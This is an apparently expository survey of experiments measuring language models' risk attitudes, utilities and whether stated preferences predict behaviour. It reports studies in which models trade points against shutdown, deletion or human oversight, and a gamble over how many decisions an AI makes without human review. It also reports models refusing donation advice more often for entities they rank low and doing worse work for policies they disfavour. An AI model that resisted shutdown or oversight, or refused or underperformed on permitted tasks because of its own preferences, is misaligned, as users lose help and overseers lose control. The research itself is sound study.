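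The kind of explanation a prompt asks for can also affect a model's choices. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid part of the gain. The prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation. A model that writes the letter first can't use the explanation to choose it, so this differs from asking for reasoning before the answer.

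In their explanations of realistic decisions, most of the older models calculated the expected value even when they chose against it. Miscalculation accounted for at most 5% of choices against the higher expected value in every model outside the GLM family, where the figure reached 11%. But the older models more often based their choice on the story instead. Among replies that chose the higher expected value, the share that ignored the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. So for these decisions, the newer models relied more on a calculation that the older models could already do.

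Models can also be stable without following expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues also tested scenarios in which models were cautious. In some, a low result had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized, and rewording moved the certainty equivalent by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the distance between the two prizes. In three other scenarios, a low result just meant less of something, such as revenue, and rewording moved it by 0.15 to 0.24, which would be 3 to 4.8 tokens on the 20-or-0 lottery. The researchers tentatively conclude that a model is stable when the prompt lets it settle on one rule, whatever the rule is.

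### Testing for an arithmetic routine

As mentioned earlier, a model that applies an averaging rule produces the same straight utility line as one that values every token equally.

GPT-5.6's behaviour in other tests suggests that its straight line comes from following a rule. It was risk-neutral in the token lottery under almost every wording, but it gave up 8% of the expected value at $10 million and became cautious when managing a pension fund. A model that valued every dollar equally would have stayed risk-neutral. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an agent with a gently curved utility function and some savings should also be nearly risk-neutral about small sums. Small gambles are therefore a poor way to tell whether an agent is following a rule or acting on how much it values money.

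A better test gives the tokens a use that makes some worth more than others. Suppose the tokens can only buy one ferry ticket, which costs 12 tokens, and any left over are worthless. A sure 11 tokens is then worth nothing, while a lottery on 20 or 0 tokens gives an even chance of a ticket. An agent that wants the ticket should choose the lottery until the sure amount reaches 12. If the ticket costs 8 tokens, the agent should take the sure amount once it reaches 8. An agent that only compares the average number of tokens will switch near 10 in both cases.

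Passing the test shows that a model can work out what the tokens are worth for a stated purpose, but it may be following an instruction instead of expressing a preference of its own. If the model fails, the experimenter has no reason to call its straight line a utility function.

### Who receives the winnings

Mikaelson and colleagues found that when the tokens had no stated use, five of their nine models were more cautious for a person than for themselves. These models switched to the sure amount earlier for a person: Kimi K3 by 1.82 tokens, GLM-5.2 by 1.14, Claude Opus 5 by 1.10, Llama 4 Maverick by 0.84 and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.39. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B showed no meaningful difference.

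Opus 5 took slightly more risk for another AI than for itself, while Llama and Kimi took less. GLM and Gemini treated the two alike.

Llama's certainty equivalent was 10.44 for itself and 9.58 for a person, so it could be risk-neutral in both cases and only break the tie at 10 tokens differently. Ties can't explain Kimi's result, because its certainty equivalent of 7.76 for a person is more than two tokens below the expected value.

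Even a clear shift has two possible explanations, because the researchers asked the models to choose for a person by estimating that person's preferences. Kimi may give more weight to protecting a person from a bad result, or it may just predict that people will be cautious, as they usually are in experiments. An experimenter could test this by telling Kimi that this particular person is indifferent between the lottery and a sure 10 tokens. If Kimi then becomes neutral, its earlier caution was a prediction about the person. If it stays cautious, its own attitude probably plays a part.

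### Realistic scenarios

The same researchers wrote thirteen scenarios with even-odds gambles, six about human affairs and seven about AI systems. In one, an agricultural adviser chooses between a grain crop with a guaranteed yield and another that yields either 7 tonnes or 1 tonne per hectare. The researchers compared each answer with the anchor described earlier, which predicts the model's answer to a bare gamble with the same numbers.

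The stories made no significant difference to Sonnet 5's answers. GPT-5.6, Gemini and DeepSeek departed from their predicted answers only for the pension fund. Their predecessors were far more responsive to context, which changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in 13 of the 21 scenarios and token tests. Low sensitivity to context makes a model predictable, but it isn't obviously desirable, since an adviser in a drought might reasonably think that the first tonne of grain matters more than the seventh.

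Opus 5 was more cautious than predicted in nine of the thirteen scenarios. The largest shift was in the autonomy scenario, where the gamble let an AI system make either 80 or 10 out of every 100 decisions without human review. Opus 5's certainty equivalent was close to the lower prize, so it would take almost any fixed number over the gamble.

We shouldn't read this as an extreme dislike of risk, because the story includes details about the gamble beyond its two numbers. The bad result happens when errors in the framework trigger a safety review. In a published reply that chose a sure 14 decisions, Opus 5 argued that such a framework was unreliable whichever result came up. It also wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. If these statements are accurate, the experiment can't measure how the utility of autonomy rises with its quantity, because the two options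 differ in other ways that the model cares about.

The bare gamble isn't a perfectly neutral baseline either. In its replies to bare gambles, Llama 4 Maverick treated the decision maker's attitude to risk as unspecified and assumed one, which varied with the stakes. It was close to risk-neutral in almost every scenario that named a decision maker and a purpose. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore record the scenarios as making Llama more willing to gamble, but the scenarios may only have replaced the attitude it had assumed.

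### The pension fund

The pension scenario shows how hard it can be to infer a utility from a realistic choice. A manager of teachers' retirement savings chooses between a fund with a fixed annual return and one that returns either 12% or 2% a year, with equal probability. The returns last for ten years.

A manager who averages the annual returns is indifferent at 7%. But $1 grows to $3.11 at 12% and to $1.22 at 2%, which is $2.16 on average. A fixed return of 8.0% gives the same amount. The switching point therefore depends on what the manager averages, as well as on the manager's attitude to risk:

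| Rule | Fixed return at which the manager is indifferent |
|---|---|
| Maximise the average final sum | 8.0% |
| Maximise the average annual return | 7.0% |
| Maximise the average logarithm of the final sum | 6.9% |
| Relative risk aversion of 5, applied to the final sum | 3.7% |

If a model switches at 7%, its position between the two prizes is 0.50 measured in annual returns but 0.40 measured in final sums. An experimenter would call it neutral by the first measure and cautious by the second. Some models also alternate between annual returns and final sums.

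Opus 5 gave opposite answers to the same offer of a fixed 5% return. In one reply it chose the fixed return, arguing that a shortfall would hurt the teachers more than a surplus would help them, and that this justified a relative risk aversion of about 5. In another it chose the gamble, claiming that the gamble was worth a fixed return of 5.9% even with a relative risk aversion of 10. The formula gives 5.9% when applied to a single year's growth but 2.8% when applied to the final sum, so the fixed 5% would have been better.

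The model seems to have picked its degree of risk aversion while writing each reply. If so, the share of sure choices at 5% may reflect how often each argument comes up, and a utility curve fitted to those shares would describe a mixture of arguments. But the explanations may not reveal the real causes of the choices, as Mikaelson and colleagues warn.

Only some of the reasons in these replies are about utility. If a shortfall hurts more than an equal surplus helps, the utility curve is concave. But a fund manager's legal duty to be prudent constrains the choice, and may apply however the outcomes compare. An experimenter can separate the two kinds of reason by keeping the numbers and removing the duty, for example by letting a private investor make the same choice with her own money.

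### Gains, losses and loss aversion

People usually dislike losing a sum more than they like winning it. Prospect theory represents this loss aversion with a factor λ. If gaining x is worth x^α, losing x is worth −λ·x^α. An agent that gives the two outcomes equal weight accepts an even chance of winning G or losing L when G^α is larger than λ·L^α. With α = 1, an agent that could lose £4 would accept only if it could win more than £9 when λ is 2.25, the classic estimate for people, or more than £4 when λ is 1.

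*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* tested nine chat models on such gambles. The estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with 1.96 for people in a recent meta-analysis. Some of these estimates are unreliable, because GPT-4o mini took the gamble 54% of the time even when the gamble had the lower expected value, and no formula described Llama 4 Maverick's choices well.

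Estimates of λ just above 1 may not show loss aversion. When the gamble and the sure option had equal expected values, most of the models usually took the sure option. In the study, any gain that exceeded a loss was at least 11% larger, such as £10 against £9. If an agent follows expected value and breaks ties in favour of the sure option, its choices therefore fit any λ between 1 and 1.11 when α is 1. GPT-5 Nano's estimates (1.005 to 1.04) are within this range, and Kimi K2.5's (1.07 to 1.28) extend above it.

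When the models rated in separate calls how winning or losing each sum would feel, eight of the nine generally rated gains more intensely than equal losses. The ratings also rose very slowly with the amount. Kimi K2.5's fitted rating for winning £10 was only 1.6 times its rating for £1, but the ratio was about 9 when it rated all the sums together. GPT-5 Nano, the only other model tested both ways, also changed from a sharp curve to nearly a straight line. Showing everything at once made the answers more linear, as it did with the older models' price lists.

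Estimating λ requires gambles that offer both a possible gain and a possible loss. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* used gambles with only gains or only losses. In a pure-loss gamble, λ multiplies every value, so a larger λ has the same effect as less noise in the choices. The paper fitted the human data with two formulas that handled this problem differently. The exponent on money was 0.04 with one and 0.87 with the other, although the average squared error was the same to three decimal places.

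The paper also compares choices about gains with choices about losses. One question offers an 80% chance of winning $5,000 or a sure $3,500, and its counterpart replaces winning with losing. Conversational models scored poorly on the paper's index of consistency between the two versions, while reasoning models scored well. But the index counts choices as consistent only if they flip between versions. An agent that takes the sure option in both scores 0, even though a concave utility function can explain its choices. People who prefer a sure gain but gamble to avoid a sure loss score 1, although prospect theory treats this pattern as an effect of framing. A low score therefore does not by itself show incoherence.

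Winning $5,000 and losing $5,000 are different outcomes, so an agent may treat them differently. A test of framing should keep the final outcomes the same:

- Receive $1,500 for sure, or take a 20% chance of $5,000.
- You have just received $5,000. Lose $3,500 for sure, or take an 80% chance of losing all of it.

Both versions leave the agent with either a sure $1,500 or a 20% chance of $5,000. If its answers differ, a single utility function for final sums can't explain them.

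### Stated odds and past payoffs

An experimenter can also show the model what each option paid in the past, without stating the odds. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* generated histories of 20 or 100 payoffs from the same gambles. Every leading model's choices moved away from expected value when it was given histories. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but very large for the conversational models and most of the smaller open-weight reasoning models. People's choices moved towards expected value.

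The average payoff in a random history can differ from what the true odds imply. One pair of options was a 33% chance of 100 and a 34% chance of 96. The first has the higher expected value, but in nearly half of all randomly drawn pairs of histories, the second has paid more on average. In those cases, a model that averages the history correctly would choose differently from one that reads the odds, even if both have the same utility function. The researchers drew only four histories of each length, so these chance differences may not have averaged out.

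Experimenters can avoid this by constructing the history so that its frequencies match the stated odds. For an even-odds lottery on 20 or 0 tokens, they can list ten payoffs of 20 and ten of 0 in random order. Any remaining difference from the results with stated odds would come from how the model reads a history or how far it trusts a small sample.

### A minimum set of variants

The fourteen price lists below each have eleven amounts, with 50 calls per amount, half in each order. This makes 7,700 calls in total.

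| Variant | Lists | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The basic lottery | 1 | Order, by fitting the two orders separately |
| Chances written as "5 in 10"; an irrelevant sentence; another answer format; reasoning switched on or off | 4 | Changes that should not matter |
| Tokens that can only buy an 8-token or a 12-token ticket | 2 | Whether the model only averages numbers |
| A person receives the winnings, in two wordings | 2 | The recipient |
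| The realistic scenario of interest, and a bare gamble with the same numbers | 2 | Context |
| The same final sums described as gains and as losses | 2 | Framing |
| An even chance of losing 10 or winning 5, 7, 9 and so on up to 25, against nothing | 1 | Loss aversion |

The loss-aversion list leaves out a win of 10 so that no choice is a tie. A model without loss aversion accepts bets with a win of 11 or more, and one with a λ of 2.25 and no curvature accepts those with a win of 23 or more.

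The experimenter should start with the ticket lists. If the model switches near 10 tokens whatever the ticket costs, the experimenter can report that it follows expected value and skip the utility curve. Otherwise, the first five lists show how much the certainty equivalent varies when nothing relevant has changed. The experimenter should publish that range next to the statistical interval, because for a model like Opus 5 the range is much larger. A difference between recipients is credible if it is about the same size in both wordings.

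## Incentives: whether the answers predict what a model does

Economists usually pay participants in their experiments based on their choices. When a question is hypothetical, people lose nothing by answering carelessly or by making themselves look braver or more generous than they are. Payment gives them a reason to work out what they prefer and to report it truthfully. It can also change the results, as it did in Holt and Laury's experiment on stakes.

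Most of the experiments on language models described so far involved no payment. Some researchers have responded by attaching consequences to a model's answers, and others by checking whether unpaid answers predict what the model does in other tasks.

### The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure

Payment doesn't help if lying pays better. Suppose an experimenter asks an agent for the smallest amount it would accept in place of a lottery, and then pays that amount. The agent will ask for too much. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a solution in 1964:

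1. The agent receives a lottery and states the smallest sure amount it would take instead.
2. The experimenter draws an offer at random.
3. If the offer is at least as large as the stated amount, the agent gets the offer. Otherwise it plays the lottery.

The agent's answer determines whether it sells the lottery but does not affect the price. The procedure is incentive compatible, meaning the agent does best by answering truthfully.

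For the √x agent from earlier, an even chance of $100 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of $25. The offer is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 100. If the agent overstates its certainty equivalent as $50, it turns down offers from $25 to $49 and keeps a lottery it values at only $25. The last column of the table gives the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as taking part.

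| Stated amount | Expected utility | Value of taking part |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 6.97 | $48.60 |
| $25 (the truth) | 7.11 | $50.53 |
| $30 | 7.10 | $50.39 |
| $50 | 6.84 | $46.85 |

Overstating by $25 costs the agent about $3.70 by its own valuation, but raises its average winnings from $59.50 to $62.75 because the lottery pays $50 on average. An agent that cared only about average winnings would be right to state $50, its true certainty equivalent.

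Stating $30 instead of $25 costs the agent only 14 cents, so it has little reason to avoid small errors. In *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, Healy (2020) mentions that the experimenter can draw offers near the likely switching point more often, though this makes the rules harder to explain.

Healy presents the procedure as a price list in which the experimenter draws one row at random and gives the agent the option it chose in that row. A false answer matters only if the experimenter draws its row, and then the agent gets the option it likes less. If the rows offer rising chances of a prize instead of rising sums of money, the same procedure gives probability equivalents, and so cardinal utilities.

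This argument assumes only that the agent never prefers one payment scheme to another that is at least as good in every row. But Healy points out that this assumption implies expected utility if the agent also merges the draw of the row and the lottery into one large lottery. An agent that merges the two but violates the independence axiom may therefore do better by lying.

The layout of the list can matter too. In a 2018 experiment by Brown and Healy, people did not answer truthfully when they saw all the rows on one screen, but did when they saw each row on a separate screen, in random order. Asking a model for each choice in a separate call is similar to the second layout.

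### Underbidding in auctions

An agent can also answer wrongly because it doesn't recognize that answering truthfully is its best strategy. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $30 to a bidder and the highest rival bid is $25. Any bid above $25 wins the item for $25, and a bid of $20 loses it. If the highest rival bid is $35 instead, the bidder can win only by paying more than the item is worth. A bid of $30 is therefore never worse than any other. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure works in much the same way, with a random number in place of the highest rival bid.

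Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four models bid in such auctions. Each auction had three bidders, and each bidder's prompt included the item's value to that bidder, from $0 to $49. In a second format, the price rose in steps and each bidder decided at every step whether to stay or leave. The table shows the average bid minus the item's value, in dollars.

| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price |
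|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models bid too little on average, whereas people in such experiments tend to bid too much. Some sealed bids were $10 to $20 off, and Gemma's were too low by more than a fifth of the average value of $24.50. Risk aversion can't explain the low bids, because bidding the full value is best whatever the bidder's attitude to risk. If a risk-neutral model understated its certainty equivalents by the same fraction, an experimenter would wrongly call it risk-averse.

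The researchers chose these old models because they still made mistakes, and treated more capable models, which already bid close to the truth, as a boundary case. The results show that an incentive-compatible procedure can produce false answers, but not that current models misplay auctions. An experimenter can test for false answers by telling the model what an item is worth to it and checking whether it reports that amount.

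Every model also did better when the format was a rising price, which requires a series of yes-or-no decisions, as a price list does. With sealed bids, a prompt that set out the payoffs in each case roughly halved the errors, but the short plans the models wrote before bidding showed no corresponding gain in understanding. Zhu, Shah and Parkes therefore recommend judging such changes by the models' choices as well as their explanations.

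### What could serve as payment

The procedure needs a prize that the agent wants and expects to receive. Money works for people, but Mikaelson and colleagues note that models can't currently use it to buy resources for themselves and don't need it to keep running. An experimenter could instead offer a payment to a person or a charity, more computing power, or a change in the model's future behavior.

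Each of these is a payment only if the model values it, and whether it does is part of what the experiment is supposed to test. The model must also believe the offer. An experimenter can really send $200 to a charity after the session, but during the call the model has only the prompt as evidence. Because it keeps no memory between calls, it can't learn that this experimenter always pays. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) also consider it difficult to give a model credible incentives in a simulation.

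A developer could make the reward real by using it in training. But training changes the model, so the experimenter would no longer be measuring the preferences it had before.

### Tokens for GPU cores, steering or money

Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether a stated consequence changes a model's choices. They used the lottery on 20 or 0 tokens and added a short explanation of what the final number of tokens would determine:

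- For the model itself or another AI, it determined either how many extra GPU cores the recipient would get (GPUs are the chips that models run on) or how strongly its future responses would be steered towards helpful and aligned behaviour. The prompt gave no exchange rate.
- For a person, each token was worth $10.

The study compared each certainty equivalent with the one for the same recipient when the tokens had no stated use. Of the 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable shift after correction for multiple testing, 18 of them towards caution. The other two shifts were smaller than one token.

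The researchers report that eight of the nine models responded. GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception, so the eight must include Qwen3-8B. But Qwen3-8B's answers about GPU cores and steering gave no valid certainty equivalents, so seven is a safer count.

The models responded to different consequences. Claude Opus 5 became more cautious when cores or steering were at stake, whether for itself or for another AI. Money for a person made no difference, but Claude Opus 5 was already cautious when choosing for people. Gemini 3.8 Flash responded only to money for a person, switching to the sure amount 0.67 tokens earlier. GLM-5.2 responded only when another AI would receive the cores or the steering.

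People also become more cautious when the stakes are real, but this resemblance doesn't show that the models believed the prompt. As with the larger dollar stakes, the models may only be imitating people. The researchers didn't try to convince the models that anyone would deliver the payoffs, and they take no position on whether the models treated the consequences as real.

The shifts might also reflect assumptions about what the tokens were worth. Without an exchange rate, a model could treat the first few extra cores as more useful than later ones. Its utility for tokens should then be concave, and cautious choices would be correct even if the stakes were hypothetical. Stating how much each additional core improves performance would remove this ambiguity.

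The kind of consequence also mattered. In the six comparisons that showed a clear difference, models were more cautious about steering than about GPU cores, so they were not just reacting to the presence of an extra sentence. Adding a trivial consequence, such as tokens that set the length of a log file, would still be useful. If a model is as cautious about log length as about GPU cores, its caution about the cores is weak evidence of how much it values them.

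### Trading points against shutdown

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) used consequences aimed more directly at the model. A model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, but choosing 3 also brought a penalty: less GPU capacity, restricted capabilities, shutdown, human oversight or deletion. The prompt gave the penalty's severity on a scale from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, choosing 2 brought free time. The researchers went through the severity levels much as an experimenter goes through a price list, asking about each one 50 times.

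The researchers tested eight models with six consequences, giving 48 combinations. The severity of the consequence had a statistically significant effect on the model's choices in 23 of them, and in 15 the model switched at some point within the range. The researchers found no trade-off in 26 combinations. They count only five (10.4%) as coherent preferences, though the paper's introduction gives 8.3%.

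This is weak evidence that models don't care about such outcomes, because the prompt also told them that their goal was to maximise points. A model that always chose 3 may just have been following that instruction. The severity ratings also can't give a cardinal utility for shutdown or deletion, because 6 out of 10 has no definite meaning. An experimenter could drop the instruction and use measurable penalties, such as losing 10%, 20% or 30% of GPU capacity.

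### Preferred outcomes as a reward for good work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, then fitted utilities to the choices with a Thurstonian model. The outcomes were political policies and lives saved among different religions, nationalities and animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

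The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese to English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each comparison, the model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two texts in both orders and judged which was better, without seeing the outcomes.

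If preferred outcomes had motivated the models, the texts they wrote for those outcomes should have won more than half of the comparisons. The table shows the results of this test and three others that changed something else in the prompt. Each of the 28 cells is one model on one task.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first text | 95% interval | Cells with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% | 0 of 28 |
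| Told to make the greatest effort, against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Told it is "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% | – |

The count of zero out of 28 doesn't rule out small advantages. Each cell had 300 comparisons, and after the correction for 28 cells, a win rate had to reach about 59% to count as clear. The pooled interval is stronger evidence because it excludes any average advantage for preferred outcomes above 3.6 points. By comparison, the instruction to make an effort had an advantage of 26.8 points.

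Zhou and Ackerman also checked several other explanations:

- The differences in utility may have been too small. But larger differences did not lead to higher win rates, and even saving 1,000 lives did not improve on a prompt with no outcome.
- The models may already have been writing as well as they could. But texts for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of comparisons with the baseline that the effort instruction easily beat.
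- The models may have needed time to consider the outcome. But allowing them to reason before writing essays made no difference.
- The judges may have missed real differences. But the effort instruction changed measurable features of the texts, such as making the incident reports 66 words longer, while preferred outcomes added fewer than two words to them.

Ackerman's online account of the work, *Do LLMs have desires*, mentions one exception. At the largest differences in utility, texts for preferred outcomes won more often, but only when the outcomes were political policies. This seems to have happened because the models did worse work for the policies they ranked low.

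### Whether a preference should raise effort

A commenter on that account suggested that post-training might break the link between a model's preferences and the quality of its work, since developers train models to answer every request well, whatever it is for. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that training for helpfulness may suppress preferences when a task is framed as helping a user.

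Expected utility theory also doesn't say that an agent must work harder for a better outcome. Extra effort is worthwhile only if

Δp · (u(outcome) − u(no outcome)) > c,

where Δp is the increase in the chance of winning and c is the cost of the effort. If a model treats the competition as fiction, or thinks that extra care won't affect who wins, Δp is close to zero and the outcome makes no difference.

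Ackerman doubts that disbelief explains the result. The harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the models' work, and in their written reasoning, the models expressed belief in the scenario much more often than suspicion. The written reasoning is better evidence than the change in the work, because a model trained to avoid helping with biological weapons may write worse when a prompt mentions them, even if it doesn't believe the sponsor exists.

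The models wrote better essays when the effort instruction asked for the best possible one. This shows that they could write better when asked, but not that they would do so for their own purposes. A professional translator may prefer one client's cause to another's and still do the same work for both. She would take more care if a client asked, but her preference would show only in which client she accepted.

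Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent set of choices is no evidence that the preferred outcomes work as incentives, which seems fair. Ackerman goes further in the online account and argues that we should assume by default that these models have no desires. The experiment gives much weaker support for this claim, because it tested only one way a desire could show itself and didn't include the latest frontier models.

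### Advice, refusals and persistence

A model's preferences may be easier to see in its decisions than in the quality of its work. Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, measured the preferences of five unnamed frontier models over 72 entities. They had the models choose between every pair and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Direct rankings of 36 of the entities agreed closely with the ratings, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order.

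They then gave the models several tasks in separate calls:

| Task | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing a hypothetical $100,000 donation | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 in all five models |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less preferred entities in all five models (0.57 to 0.83) |
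| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | Slightly more accurate for preferred entities in two models, the reverse in one, no clear effect in two |
| Multi-step tasks with software tools | No significant effect in any model |

The effects on accuracy were tiny. One model's accuracy was 88.9% for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred. The multi-step tasks used only each model's top five and bottom five entities, and Slama and colleagues warn that this was too little data to detect a small effect.

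The donation results are less impressive than the correlations suggest. Asking which entity a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers, so we should expect similar answers. The prompt for pairwise advice also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the model to use its own preferences. The refusals are more informative, since the prompt did not ask for them, and they could affect ordinary users.

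Preferences may also affect how long a model keeps working. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a multi-step task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money. This need not contradict Zhou and Ackerman's result, because continuing is a choice, and a model may choose differently for different recipients even if the quality of its writing stays the same.

Preferences can also differ between questionnaires and games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from standard one-off questions and from their choices in strategic games. The models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in the one-off questions than in the games, so predictions based on those answers would have overestimated their generosity in the games.

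Slama and colleagues' correlations compare only rankings, so they test ordinal utilities. Testing cardinal utilities requires a decision that depends on the spacing between them. Suppose a model's fitted utilities for three charities are 0, 0.6 and 1. In a separate call, a user asks whether to give $100 to the middle charity or enter a draw that sends the money to the best charity with probability p and to the worst otherwise. The model should start recommending the draw when p reaches about 0.6. If it starts only when p reaches 0.9, the ranking may still be right, but the spacing doesn't predict the model's advice.

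### Whether stated beliefs match actions

Most real decisions don't come with stated probabilities. To infer a model's utilities from such decisions, the experimenter also needs to know what the model believes, and the obvious way to find out is to ask. Yamin and colleagues developed a test of whether a model's stated beliefs can explain its actions. The test doesn't assume any particular utility function.

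In one test, researchers give a model the details of a medical case and ask for the probability that the patient has a certain condition. In a separate call, they give it the same case and ask it to choose an action. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the condition, the action it chooses should provide no further evidence of whether the patient has it.

Suppose a model states a 30% probability of disease for each of 200 patients and treats 100 of them. If 40 of the treated patients and 20 of the untreated ones have the disease, the model's choices contain information that its stated probabilities left out. Yamin and colleagues prove that if such a difference is not due to chance, no agent in a broad class of nearly rational decision makers could hold the stated beliefs and act this way. A second test checks whether, as the stated probability rises, the model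 shifts towards actions that are better when the patient has the disease.

In diagnostic tasks from four medical settings, the models' actions revealed information that their stated beliefs lacked, though the discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

Even a moderate difference between the probability a model states and the one it acts on can distort a utility estimate. When a patient is ill with probability p, a doctor who is indifferent about treating them must consider a missed case (1 − p)/p times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If a model is indifferent when its stated probability is 20%, the experimenter calculates a ratio of 4. But if the model is acting on a probability of 30%, the correct ratio is about 2.3.

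In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then find the costs that best explain the decisions. These costs could be wrong if the model's stated probabilities differ from its real beliefs. The utility function for wealth in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* has the same problem. Experimenters who use stated probabilities should first test them against the model's actions, then report how much the utilities change if the model's real beliefs differ from its stated ones.
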